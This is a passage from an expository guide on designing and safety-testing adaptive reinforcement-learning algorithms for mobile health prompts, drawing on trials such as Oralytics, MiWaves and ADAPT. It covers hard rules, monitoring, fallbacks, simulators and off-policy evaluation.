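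**Quiet hours** work only if the software has the right time. In MiWaves, if a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the algorithm's record of whether it was morning or evening could become wrong and stay wrong at later decision points until the team fixed the fault. In an app that used such a record to enforce quiet hours, the same fault could send prompts at night, so it is safer to check the phone's own clock just before delivery. Oralytics had less need for quiet hours because it sent prompts only in the hour before the times participants said they usually brushed.

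An **off switch** should work on the phone itself. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Oralytics software drew up a long schedule of prompts every morning, which the phone stored in case the server failed. If an off switch worked only through the server, the phone would keep delivering stored prompts during a failure. Some users will mute the app in the phone's settings instead. Unless the software checks for this, it will count prompts that never appeared as delivered and learn that prompts don't work.

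Designers who block prompts during driving also have to decide what the app does when the sensor gives no reading. The cautious choice is to treat a missing reading as driving, but this stops all prompts for anyone whose sensor breaks.

These rules should apply before the random draw. If the software draws "send" with probability 0.4 and a separate filter then blocks the prompt, the log will record a probability of 0.4 when the real one was zero. Analysts using the log will then misjudge the effect of prompts. The software should instead mark Nadia as unavailable and make no draw.

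### Hard rules and penalties

As mentioned earlier, a large penalty in the reward would not reliably stop prompts to drivers. An algorithm that maximizes expected reward would still send one if

g > p · λ,

where g is the estimated gain from the prompt, p is the probability that the user is driving and λ is the penalty. Suppose the estimated gain is 60 steps, p is 0.05 and the penalty is worth 1,000 steps. The expected penalty is only 50 steps, so the algorithm sends the prompt. A hard rule that blocks prompts whenever p exceeds 0.01 would stop it, however large the gain.

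An optimizer is also most likely to accept the penalty when it happens to overestimate the gain. A larger λ makes this rarer, but a single false "driving" reading would then add a very large loss to the data. That could distort what the algorithm learns about harmless prompts at similar moments.

A penalty cannot fully block a prompt when the policy has to randomize. Oralytics kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so even with the full 200-point penalty, it would still send one at one decision point in five. This is acceptable for a toothbrushing reminder but not for a prompt to a driver.

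Penalties therefore suit only burdens that designers would trade against benefits, such as the mild annoyance of a sixth prompt in a week. Hard rules, however, cover only what their designers foresaw and what the sensors can detect, and a series of prompts can wear someone out even if the rules allow each one. Aboze and Owobowale (2026), in *Learning to Intervene*, recommend a similar division, in which the learned policy selects candidate actions and fixed rules reject the unsafe ones. They also warn that such rules cannot guarantee safety by themselves, and their framework is so far untested.

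### What SAFE_DTx proposes and tested

*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) applies hard rules to software that treats health conditions. One part predicts the patient's short-term response to each possible action and estimates how certain that prediction is. A second part removes every action that breaks a rule set by medical experts, then picks the best of the remaining actions. If the predictions are too uncertain, the software switches to the lowest-risk treatment and flags the patient for a clinician. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, the only action allowed is to alert a person.

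Rim compared the design with a fixed schedule and a greedy policy without safety rules, using 100 simulated patients with depression over 56 days. The reward was whether the patient completed the day's intervention. Interventions that were too frequent or too intense could cause a sharp drop in mood.

| Strategy | Interventions completed | Completion rate | Unsafe days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 1,146 | 88.8% | 0 |
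| Greedy policy | 2,098 | 41.1% | 2,895 (51.7%) |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | 1,227 (21.9%) |

The safe policy had the highest completion rate but the lowest total engagement, and more than a fifth of days under the fixed schedule were unsafe. These results contradict Rim's statements that the safe policy achieved the greatest total engagement and that the fixed schedule had no explicit safety incidents.

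This may be because the safe policy intervened less often. The completion rates imply that it offered only about 1,290 interventions in 5,600 patient-days, compared with 2,800 for the fixed schedule and 5,100 for the greedy policy. In a simulation where too many interventions cause harm, a policy that does little will look safe, so the test needed a comparison with a policy that never intervenes. The test also included no algorithm with a penalty, so it cannot show whether hard rules work better than penalties. Rim presents the simulation as a check that the design can enforce its rules, not as evidence that it helps patients.

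### The cost of forced exploration

Designers often set a minimum and maximum probability of sending a prompt, a practice called **probability clipping**. Because of the minimum, some users receive prompts that are likely to harm them, based on the algorithm's data.

Suppose an app has 12 decision points a week, as ADAPT does, and keeps the probability of sending a prompt at each one between 0.1 and 0.9. Ruth responds badly to every prompt, and the algorithm has learned this. It still sends her an average of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 prompts a week, or 43 over 36 weeks, and she has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one in any given week. Similarly, a user who benefits from every prompt misses an average of 1.2 a week because of the 0.9 cap. Some real systems explore more.

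| System | Range of probabilities | Decision points a week | Weekly prompts to a user they harm | Weekly prompts withheld from a user they always help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1–0.9 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| HeartSteps, version 2 | 0.1–0.8 | 35 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Oralytics and MiWaves | 0.2–0.8 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Researchers usually justify this randomness by saying that it makes later analysis possible. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that Oralytics has limits so that the algorithm can keep learning and researchers have enough data to answer their scientific questions.

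If a prompt is sent with probability p, the information a decision point provides about the effect of prompts is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Lowering the minimum probability from 0.1 to 0.01 would spare Ruth about one prompt a week, but analysts would need nine times as many decision points to estimate the effect with the same precision.

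However, Ruth gains little from this information if the algorithm learns only from her data. With the starting estimate and noise assumed earlier for Nadia, halving the variance of the estimate would take about 93 weeks at 12 decision points a week and a probability of 0.1. The argument is much stronger when the software pools everyone's data, as Oralytics does, or when the results will improve the app for later users. In both cases most of the benefit goes to other people, so participants should know this before they agree to take part.

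For mild prompts in a trial, 1.2 prompts a week seems acceptable. It is harder to justify in an app whose data nobody plans to analyse. Designers could also lower the minimum for a user once the evidence of harm is strong, as long as the software records the change. No minimum should apply where a prompt could cause serious harm.

### Answers that may reveal a crisis

An app that asks about mood or drug use may get an answer that needs a response from a person. Researchers who use phone surveys to study suicide risk have had to plan for this. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed a panel for their *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*. The panel included scientists, clinicians, ethicists, legal experts and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

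Ninety-four percent of the panel agreed that staff should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72 percent wanted a response within 12. If software can't monitor answers continuously, 89.5 percent wanted someone to review them at least every weekday. The panel considered automated messages sufficient for low or moderate risk, but 94 percent wanted staff to contact anyone at high risk directly. Only half favoured asking emergency services to check on the person. Some panel members warned that police visits can be dangerous, particularly for people from ethnic minorities.

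The panel could not agree on how to turn answers into a level of risk, and thresholds vary widely between studies. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) surveyed adults with recent suicidal thoughts three times a day for 30 days. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* describes a study of sexual and gender minority youth, and *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes one in China.

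| Participants | Answer that triggers contact | Staff respond within | If the participant does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with recent suicidal thoughts | 3 or more out of 5 for active suicidal thoughts | 12 hours | Three attempts and an email listing sources of help, then no further action |
| Sexual and gender minority youth | 9 or 10 out of 10 for the urge to kill oneself | 12 hours | Staff notify an emergency contact after two hours |
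| Participants in the Chinese study | More than 4 out of 6 for suicidal thoughts, or any self-harm | 15 minutes | Staff contact the parents after 15 minutes |

The alert threshold determines how many staff a programme needs. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of this research, describes one study in which staff contacted 32 percent of the adolescents for a risk assessment within four weeks. At that rate, staff would have to do more than 11 assessments a day for an app with 1,000 similar users. Another study in the review alerted staff only to a suicide attempt or to severe suicidal thoughts with intent or a plan, and less than 1 percent of responses required contact.

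Some teams rely on the software instead. In *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes*, the survey shows crisis lines, asks participants how they would respond to suicidal thoughts, and helps them identify people to contact, depending on how severe their answers are. The *SIMON* team decided against responding to answers in real time, noting that there is no agreed threshold for acute risk and that phones upload the data only over Wi-Fi. Participants get helpline information several times during the study. Users of an app that works this way need to know that nobody is reading their answers as they arrive.

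Unanswered surveys need their own rule. *Dynamic Regulatory Processes in the Transition From Suicidal Ideation to Action*, a study protocol for adults leaving psychiatric hospital, has staff get in touch after one, two and four days without answers. After the first such lapse, they wait at least two days, presumably to avoid pestering people. Another study in the review phoned participants after 72 hours without data. Nock and colleagues recommend agreeing on a plan with each participant beforehand. Under a fixed rule like this, staff would also contact a user whom a learned policy has stopped contacting because of an incorrect estimate. A phone call after three days without answers would be excessive for a toothbrushing app, but not for an app that asks about despair.

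Alerts also miss people who hide how they feel. Knorr and Ammerman found that participants commonly concealed or understated suicidal thoughts in the surveys. The researchers asked about motives such as avoiding contact from the study team and fear of the police or involuntary hospitalization. Some participants wanted more information about which answers would lead to a call. Providing this information may build trust, but it also shows people which answers to avoid. The calls did not appear to do harm. After an unusually high rating, suicidal thoughts increased less when staff had completed a check-in, although the study did not randomize the check-ins.

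A reassuring answer is therefore weak evidence that a user is safe. While an alert is open, the software should also pause its ordinary prompts, because a cheerful suggestion to take a walk could seem callous. Designers who cannot arrange any response should probably not ask the question. There is little evidence on which response works best, partly because more than half of the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* did not describe their safety procedures in detail.

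### Red, yellow and green issues

Fixed rules protect users only while the software works. In their 2026 guidelines for monitoring it, Trella and colleagues sort problems into three levels.

| Level | What the problem affects | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Users' experience or the scientific value of the data | A user gets far too many prompts | Fix it immediately |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or choose actions | The server does not supply the user's current state | Alert the developers, who have more time to fix it |
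| Green | Later analysis of the data | Nobody has documented the repair of a crash | Write down what happened and tell the analysts |

In MiWaves, the software was supposed to raise a red alarm if a participant got prompts at more than 80 percent or less than 20 percent of decision points in seven days. With 14 decision points, this means 12 or more prompts, or 2 or fewer. Trella and colleagues report no such alarms in either trial.

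That is surprising for MiWaves. If every prompt had a probability of 0.5, chance alone would put a participant outside the limits in 1.3 percent of weeks. The 122 participants had 488 full weeks in total, so about six alarms should have occurred even with nothing wrong. Perhaps the check did not run as written.

The limits also conflict with the probability range. If the algorithm had correctly learned to prompt a participant rarely and used the minimum probability of 0.2, that participant would get two or fewer prompts in 45 percent of weeks. Each of those weeks would set off an alarm even though the policy was working properly. The Oralytics limits avoid most of these false alarms because they apply only to participants who got a prompt at all 14 decision points or at none.

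### What went wrong in Oralytics and MiWaves

Both trials had real faults, and neither team could have prevented all of them.

| Trial | Fault | Participants affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The server sent out blank prompt schedules | Some, number not reported | The team fixed the fault the next business day |
| Oralytics | The algorithm was unavailable on two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23 or 24 each day | Phones used their stored schedules |
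| Oralytics | The algorithm could not read its database on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | The software assigned prompts with probability 0.5 |
| Oralytics | App-use data were missing or unreadable on eight days | 2 | The software left these data out of its updates |
| Oralytics | The system saved data incorrectly | 7 | The team excluded all seven from its analyses |
| MiWaves | The algorithm's list still included people whom staff had removed as fraudulent | At least 1 | One participant got another's action, and the team fixed the fault within a day |
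| MiWaves | The server ran low on memory twice, and the algorithm and its database crashed | Number not reported | The team added memory and a new alarm, which later went off once |

Staff, not an automatic check, found the blank schedules. The stored schedules presumably didn't help because the phones had received a new, empty schedule. Trella and colleagues describe this as a green issue, even though participants didn't receive prompts they should have.

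The seven lost records raise a similar question, because they amount to 9 percent of the participants and the definition of a red issue includes damage to the scientific value of the data. Yet the published tally for Oralytics lists 15 yellow issues and no red ones, probably because the team counted only problems in the algorithm's own software. Trella and colleagues draw this boundary explicitly in their earlier framework. The boundary helps to decide which developers should fix a problem, but measuring how often problems affected participants or data requires a count for the whole system.

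Some faults appear only as a trial grows, so a pilot with a handful of users cannot reveal them. The Oralytics algorithm requested app-use data for each participant. Once enough people had joined, it exceeded the limit on requests per minute, and the replies came back empty.

The Oralytics team had little time to prepare, so it wrote broad checks, such as a single alarm for any failed communication with the server, and then spent longer tracing the cause of each fault. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote more specific checks, which took more work before launch but made faults easier to fix.

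### When the fallback is a coin flip

A **fallback** is a procedure that designers set in advance for when the policy or its data fail. In Oralytics, the phone used its stored schedule if it could not get a new one. If the algorithm could not choose actions, the software sent each prompt with probability 0.5. The software also left faulty data out of updates. MiWaves also used a probability of 0.5, and it kept the last working policy if an update failed.

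The Oralytics trial used all three of its fallbacks. Trella and colleagues argue that without them, the team would have had to improvise changes during the trial, and other scientists could not have known exactly what treatment the participants received. A probability of 0.5 is also simple, needs no data about the user, and provides the most information per decision point.

However, it can be a poor choice for the user. Over 14 decision points it sends seven prompts on average and has a 91 percent chance of sending at least five, even if the policy would have sent that user only one or two. If the failure lasts about a day, as most did in these trials, the difference is less than one prompt and hardly matters.

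The stored schedules are more worrying because they can last for weeks. The schedule uses the policy with the participant's current data on the first day and with older data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, every prompt has a probability of 0.5. The phone downloads a new schedule only when the participant opens the app, so someone who opened it on the first day and never again would get coin-flip decisions from day 15 to day 70, or about 56 prompts. The penalty for sending too often would not affect any of these prompts, and people who have stopped opening the app may be the most tired of it.

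*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, the 2024 version of the guidelines, called for a fallback probability that is "reasonable in the individual's current context". The 2026 version omits this condition and gives 0.5 as an example.

A better fallback would be easy to build. The phone could store each user's average prompt probability from the past two weeks and use it during a failure. Someone with an average of 0.1 would then get 1.4 prompts a week instead of seven. If a user had not opened the app for two weeks, the probability could fall gradually instead of returning to 0.5. Caps, quiet hours and the off switch should apply to the fallback too.

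The guidelines also allow an effective fallback to lower a red issue to yellow, since users still receive the intervention. That makes sense for users who need prompts, but the fallback may cause the harm when the policy was protecting a user from them.

### Practical lessons from LowSalt4Life 2

A policy can pass all these checks and still choose badly. Trella and colleagues define failures of learning as technical ones, such as malformed data. Their definition excludes poor starting estimates and distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy learned from and those in which it is used. If Nadia starts working nights, her data will still arrive in the right format and her probabilities will stay within range, but the prompts may come while she is asleep. Detecting such shifts requires other methods and matters most after release.

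LowSalt4Life 2 added a check on whether the software sent notifications as often as the policy specified. The trial tests an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the app may send a notification, and in one group an algorithm learns when to send it. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, grouped these moments by the intended probability of a notification, in steps of 0.05, and compared that probability with the share of moments in each group when the app sent one. If the intended probability is about 0.6, the app should send a notification roughly 60 percent of the time.

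The two differed significantly in three of the groups, which the team considered acceptable. With about 20 groups, one such difference would be likely by chance, so three is slightly more than expected. This check could detect a fault like the one in MiWaves, where the software applied one person's action to another, if the fault affected enough decisions. It doesn't test whether the intended probabilities were good.

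The team also reran each algorithm update on its own computers and compared the results with those from the cloud. Through monitoring, the team found that software updates had disrupted data collection, and it fixed the problem within days. An analyst read a report on every participant's algorithm update, which was feasible because there were only two per person, at two and four months. For an app whose algorithm updates every night, software would have to do most of this review.

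Small samples can break the learning algorithm. Suppose every participant who got a notification on a holiday opened the app, and nobody without one did. An ordinary logistic regression would push the estimated effect towards infinity. Gonzalez and colleagues prevent this with starting assumptions that pull estimates towards zero, more strongly for complicated combinations of circumstances. They also let the model include such combinations only when there are enough data. A version that always included them took more than 14 days to run one simulated trial, which would be too slow for most apps that learn during use.

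Sometimes the algorithm has to act in a situation its data doesn't cover. A trial that starts in summer has no cold days to learn from, but it still needs a notification probability for the first cold day. The LowSalt4Life 2 software uses the probability for the most similar weather it has data on, such as "cool", or an average over all kinds of weather. It also uses an average if the weather reading is missing.

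These substitutes are sensible for weather but would be dangerous for driving. If the driving sensor failed, averaging over "driving" and "not driving" would give a probability of prompting above zero, so the software could prompt someone who is driving. Designers therefore need to decide separately for each input what the software should do when a value is missing or new.

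## Testing the policy in a simulator

Designers can test many of these choices on simulated users before prompting real people. A simulator is a set of user models, usually fitted to data from an earlier trial. At each decision point, the policy picks an action, the models produce the user's response, and the policy learns from it as it would in real use.

The method used for Oralytics comes from Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. They call design decisions for a trial a "one-way door", because changing the algorithm after the trial starts could invalidate the results. They judge a design by how well it serves each user, whether it can run on the data and computing time available, and whether its results hold up when the assumptions change. The procedure below follows their method, with simple baselines added.

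1. Fit models of users to earlier data, often one model per person, so that simulated users differ as much as real ones.
2. Check the simulated histories against the real ones.
3. Add effects that the data lack, such as the response to a message nobody has sent yet.
4. Run the rival policies many times, along with simple baselines such as never sending and sending at random.
5. Change the assumptions and run everything again.
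6. Fix the design, and only then start the trial.

### Simulating messages that nobody sent

The first Oralytics simulator used data from ROBAS 2, a study that tracked the brushing of 32 people for 28 days. Participants received no messages, so the data show how people brush without prompts but not how they respond to them.

Even ordinary brushing was hard to model. The team first fitted a single model to everyone, but its simulated users were too similar to each other and too consistent from day to day. Fitting a separate model of the same type to each person worked for some people, but the simulated versions of others were still too consistent. The team therefore added two types of model that were more flexible, which first determine whether the person brushes and then for how long. For each person, the team used the type with the smallest prediction error.

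The simulated users skipped 40 percent of sessions, compared with 38 percent in the real data. When they brushed, they averaged 131 seconds instead of 138. The overall variance of brushing times matched to within 3 percent. A stricter check compared each real session with the prediction for that person. Its result should be about 1 if the models contain the right amount of random variation, but for brushing time it was 3.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.3. Trella and colleagues describe their intervals as close to 1, which overstates the fit. Some people's brushing was evidently much less predictable than it was in their models, and this was not visible in the overall variance.

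The team then had to invent a size for the effect of a message. They assumed it was no larger than the effects of ordinary circumstances, such as the time of day or the previous day's brushing. They also assumed that people differ in their response to messages about as much as in their response to those circumstances. This is a sensible way to choose a size, but the team could not use ROBAS 2 to confirm that messages help at all.

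The team compared six learning algorithms in four versions of the simulator, where message effects were either shared across users or specific to each user, and brushing habits were either stable or changed over time. Each test consisted of 100 simulated trials with 72 users. A simple linear model that pooled everyone's data performed best in every version, both on average and for users at the 25th percentile. Pooling worked best even when users responded differently, because it gave the algorithm more data to learn from. A more realistic model that allowed for skipped sessions did slightly worse, probably because it had more parameters to learn. With pooling, the two models differed by less than a second of brushing, so the linear model's speed and reliability were better reasons to choose it than its performance.

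All six candidates were learning algorithms, and the comparison did not include random sending or never sending. Given the skip rate and brushing time above, simulated users without messages would average roughly 80 seconds a session. In the versions with stable habits, the six algorithms averaged 97 to 109 seconds. Messages appeared to work well only because the team had built a benefit into the simulator. The results don't show how much of the gain came from learning when to send and how much from sending messages at all.

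The team also noticed that their tests could unintentionally give an algorithm an unfair advantage. When an algorithm's starting estimates came from ROBAS 2, it had little left to learn, because the simulator was built from the same data. Designers can avoid this by using separate data for the starting estimates and the simulator.

### Revising the simulator after each deployment

In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026), Gazi, Gao and colleagues propose keeping the simulator in use after the first trial. A digital twin is a computer model repeatedly updated with data from the thing it represents. Many medical twins represent one patient, but a JITAI-Twin represents the whole group an app is meant for, because the next trial will enrol different people. The team uses the twin to choose a policy, runs the trial, refits the models to the new data and then designs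 the next version.

The recommended process starts with a diagram of what affects what. Designers then gather earlier data, fill the gaps, build a base simulator and create variants of it. Earlier data always has gaps, as in the HeartSteps project. Between its first and second versions, the project moved from sedentary adults in Michigan to people with high blood pressure in Seattle, changed wristbands and began measuring app engagement. The planned third version aims to improve how people feel about activity, which nobody had measured before, so the team infers those feelings from how much people walked with and without prompts.

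Gazi and colleagues recommend filling such gaps with experts' estimates and then varying the estimates. Each variant should still reproduce known facts, such as how much users differ from one another. Designers can also increase the random variation to allow for a new population or season.

Simplifications that suit a simulator for one version of a program may not suit the next. The simulator for the second version of HeartSteps replayed recorded sequences of circumstances such as location and weather. This kept daily patterns realistic but assumed that prompts do not affect those circumstances. The assumption is safe for weather, but prompts can affect engagement, so the third version's simulator models how a person's state responds to them.

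Revising a simulator after every deployment is still mostly a proposal. Each example simulator the team has published informed only one deployment, and nobody has tested whether following the recommended steps produces better policies. A good argument for revising is that the best data for checking a simulator come from the trial it was built to plan. Those data arrive too late to change that trial, but they can be used to plan the next one.

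### ADAPT's 28 simulated people

The ADAPT simulator shows what thorough work of this kind can achieve. Liu and colleagues built it from an earlier ADAPT trial, which randomized activity suggestions twice a day with probability 0.5 for 12 weeks. Of the 43 people who completed the trial, the team kept 28. They excluded eight for having too little wristband or survey data and seven because their scores for feelings about activity were persistently near the top of the scale.

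For each simulated person, the software generates events in order, following the benefit and burden pathways in ADAPT's causal diagram. The models for steps and feelings use data from the whole group, while those for perceived usefulness use only one person's data. The software adds realistic randomness by resampling the models' past errors in a way that keeps some of their pattern over time.

The data were too sparse to estimate every link reliably, so the team adjusted some estimates slightly towards what experts expected. For example, they assumed that suggestions help a little and that people walk less when they have recently received many of them. The simulator's behaviour therefore partly reflects these assumptions.

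To check the fit, the team simulated each person 100 times with the suggestions that person had received. It then counted how many real measurements fell within the middle 95 percent of simulated values.

| Measurement | Share of real values inside the 95 percent range |
|---|---|
| Weekly feelings score | 92.7% |
| Steps in the next four hours | 89.9% |
| Expected feelings about activity | 93.8% |
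| Page views, wristband wear and daily check-ins | 97.7% |

A well-calibrated simulator would score about 95 percent. Step counts fell outside the range twice as often as they should, but overall the match is good for models based on 12 weeks of patchy data. The test was lenient, though, because the team had fitted the models to the same people.

The check is also a poor test of the effect of prompts, which matters most for comparing policies. In Nadia's example, a prompt raised her step count by 0.10 on the log scale, and her counts had a standard deviation of 2. A simulator that left out this effect would cover 94.97 percent of her prompted moments instead of 95 percent. A better test is to compare prompted with unprompted moments in both the real and the simulated data, using people whom the team left out of the fitting. Gazi and colleagues recommend checking both effect sizes and predictions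 for held-out people.

### Five learning algorithms against a coin flip

Liu and colleagues then ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people for 36 weeks. They compared five versions of the learning algorithm against never sending and against sending at random with probability 0.5. To keep the test fair, they never set an algorithm's starting estimates using data from the person it was being tested on.

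The tests used three versions of the simulator, which differed in how much a good policy could achieve. The measure was how far a strong policy could raise each simulated person's 36-week total score above never sending, divided by the random variation in that person's total. It averaged 0.48 in the base version, 0.28 in a version with more burden from suggestions, and 0.81 in one with more benefit.

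| Version of the learning algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, weekly discount factor 0.9 | No detectable difference from random sending |
| Standard, weekly discount factor 0.5 | Worse than with 0.9 |
| Standard, plus a separate estimate of each week's long-term value | No better than standard, and slightly worse when suggestions achieved little |
| Standard, plus the early signal of falling usefulness | No detectable difference from random sending |
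| Early signal, plus a separate reward for each decision | Slightly better than random sending in the first two simulators, clearly better in the third |

Only the last version beat the coin flip. The others failed partly because there was little to gain. Even the strong policy behind the figure of 0.48 improved the total by only about half of the total's random variation, although it had trained on 5,000 simulated histories of the same person, received every weekly score and could send always or never. A learning algorithm in the trial gets one history per person, with missing scores, and has to keep its probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

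The algorithm also had very little data for the number of coefficients it had to estimate. Its formula for the value of an action has 27 coefficients, 11 of which describe how the effect of a suggestion depends on the situation, and it gets at most 36 weekly scores to estimate them. In the simulations, its estimates of these effects started at zero, so it began with probabilities near 0.5. The standard version's probabilities then barely changed, so it was still sending almost at random, which is largely why it tied with random sending.

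The winning version eases this shortage by splitting each weekly score across the week's decisions, based partly on the steps each suggestion had probably caused. With this extra information, the algorithm moved suggestions towards the morning. The version's clear win needs some caution because the team created the third simulator by strengthening the path from suggestions through steps to the feelings score, and the winning version depends on that path. The simulator and the algorithm also share a causal diagram, which probably helped all five versions.

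This experiment is a strong argument for requiring simple baselines. Comparing a learned policy with never sending measures the benefit of suggestions and the benefit of timing them well together, and only a comparison with random sending separates the two. If a learned policy only matches random sending, designers should use random sending, because it needs no learning software that could fail overnight.

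The winning algorithm mainly shifted suggestions to the morning. A fixed rule could do the same for everyone, for example by sending with probability 0.7 in the morning and 0.3 in the afternoon. Such a rule would have been a useful additional baseline, because the small gain may not require personal learning.

The number of simulated trials can also give false confidence. The 200 trials contain 15,000 simulated participants, but all are copies of 28 people with random variation added. Running more trials makes the averages more precise but doesn't show whether those 28 people resemble the people who will enrol. For the real trial, Liu and colleagues chose the only version that beat random sending. That choice is defensible, but the evidence that learning will help participants is weak.

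### What a good fit cannot show

**Untried patterns of prompts** are the largest gap. The earlier ADAPT trial used a coin flip 14 times a week to decide whether to send each person a suggestion. A person would get at most one suggestion, or at least 13, in only 0.18 percent of weeks, so fewer than one such week would be expected in the 336 weeks of data from 28 people. Yet a learned policy that settled at a probability of 0.9 would send at least 11 of 12 possible suggestions in two weeks out of three. The simulator's response to such weeks comes from its equations, not from anything the team has observed. The same is true of its responses after week 12, which cover the last two-thirds of the planned trial.

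To keep the ADAPT simulator stable, the team also limited continuous values to the range in the earlier data and required any feedback from one week to the next to fade. All 8,400 test histories ran for 36 weeks without breaking down numerically. But these safeguards rule out a spiral in which suggestions lower engagement further and further. The simulator also doesn't model people leaving the trial, so no policy can cause a simulated person to quit.

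**A wrong causal structure** can fit the data just as well as the right one. Suppose an app has 12 decision points a week, and in the earlier data a coin flip decided whether to send a prompt at each one. In simulator A, every prompt raises the weekly score by 0.05. In simulator B, only the first nine prompts do, and each further prompt lowers the score by 0.3. The simulators behave identically in the 98 percent of weeks with nine prompts or fewer, so the usual checks could hardly distinguish them. With 11 prompts, A predicts a gain of 0.55 and B a loss of 0.15. A policy tuned on A would learn to send prompts as often as possible.

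Designers can guard against this by testing the policy in simulators that contradict its assumptions. Some simulator variants for the third version of HeartSteps deliberately use a different causal diagram from the algorithm's. For ADAPT, Liu and colleagues changed the strength of the benefit and burden pathways but left wider tests of the diagram for later.

A simulator that ignores **data delays** can make an unworkable design look good. The Oralytics team wanted to use the morning's brushing to decide on the evening message, but dropped the idea because the data arrive only after the user opens the app, which many people would not do in time. In a simulator that delivers all data instantly, this input would have seemed helpful. The ADAPT simulator reproduces unanswered surveys, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully reproduce the delays in wristband, survey and app data.

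**Users excluded from fitting** may be the ones a policy harms. ADAPT's simulated people all come from participants who completed the earlier trial and supplied enough data. Gazi and colleagues warn against removing disengaged users, because they will also appear in the next deployment and may be the most important. The seven excluded people with very high scores had almost no room to improve, so a policy could only leave them as they were or make them feel worse about activity. If the new trial enrols people like them, the simulator cannot show that harm.

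If the data lack certain kinds of users, designers can add simulated ones, such as a user who quits after ten prompts in a row, one who stops answering surveys in week three, and one who never benefits from a prompt. The results would show whether the policy sends fewer prompts or surveys when it should, but they would not predict how often harm will occur.

### Harms that an average hides

Trella and colleagues report the 25th percentile of users' average rewards alongside the overall average. This shows how people with low rewards fare, but the policy may harm people whose rewards stay high. Suppose messages irritate Marcus so much that his average brushing time falls from 125 seconds to 118, while another user's rises from 50 to 55. The 25th percentile could go up even though Marcus is worse off. Designers should therefore also simulate each person with no prompts and report how many people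 do worse with the policy, and by how much.

Early results need to be reported separately, because a user who leaves in week two doesn't benefit from a policy that only becomes good in week eight. Trella and colleagues plot the average reward at several points during the simulated trial. Gazi and colleagues suggest comparing algorithms over a shorter period if early disengagement is a concern.

Neither paper proposes measuring runs of consecutive prompts, which a weekly average doesn't show. An average of seven prompts a week could mean one every day, or 14 in one week and none in the next. Chance alone can produce long runs. Over the 140 decision points of Oralytics, the longest run for a user with a constant prompt probability of 0.5 would typically be about 6 prompts. At the maximum probability of 0.8, it would be about 16, which is more than a week without a break. Designers should report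 the longest run for the typical user and for the most heavily prompted 5 percent, along with the most prompts any user gets in a week.

If the policy also decides when to ask questions, designers should report how many questions it asked each user each month, including unanswered ones. This would reveal whether the policy asks constantly, as happened in Rawashdeh's simulations.

### Fixing the design before the trial

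Different measures can favour different policies, so the team should decide how it will choose between them before it sees the results. It could require a policy to beat random sending by a set margin in the base simulator and to leave no more people worse off than never sending would. If no learned policy meets these criteria, the trial should use a simpler rule. Without criteria set in advance, a team that has spent a year on a learning algorithm can usually find some variant of the simulator in which the algorithm outperforms the alternatives.

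The final simulation should run the exact software planned for the trial, including its caps, probability limits and fallbacks. Designs often change late. The 2022 Oralytics simulations kept the probability of a message between 0.35 and 0.75, but the trial allowed 0.2 to 0.8, which can lead to longer silences and longer runs of messages. The simulations should be rerun after a change like that.

Gazi and colleagues also recommend documenting the assumptions, changes and results before each deployment. If the team saves the simulator's predictions too, it can use the trial to test the simulator. For example, if real participants complete far fewer check-ins in week 20 than almost all simulated participants did, the team should fix the engagement model before using it to plan another trial.

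## Estimating a new policy's effect from earlier trial data

Designers can also compare policies without simulating users. **Off-policy evaluation** estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under a different one. Micro-randomized trials suit this method well because the software sent prompts at random, so some of its recorded choices match those the new policy would have made.

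### Weighting recorded moments

The simplest method is **importance sampling**. A recorded moment gets more weight if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the trial's software did. For single decisions, the estimated average reward is

(1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / p(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Rᵢ is the reward at moment i, π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and p(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the trial's software assigned to that action.

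Suppose a trial sent prompts with probability 0.6, and people averaged 300 steps after a prompt and 250 without one. A new policy would send them with probability 0.9. Prompted moments get a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and unprompted ones 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The estimated average under the new policy is 0.6 × 1.5 × 300 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 250 = 295 steps, compared with 280 in the trial.

The estimate depends on the recorded probabilities being correct. If the log records 0.6 for moments when the software prompted with probability 0.3, prompted moments get half the weight they should. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a simulation of a home-visiting programme with 500 families and 16 decisions each. With wrong probabilities, importance sampling overestimated the new policy's total reward by 79 points on average, although no policy in that simulation could score more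 than 16.

### Adding a model of the outcome

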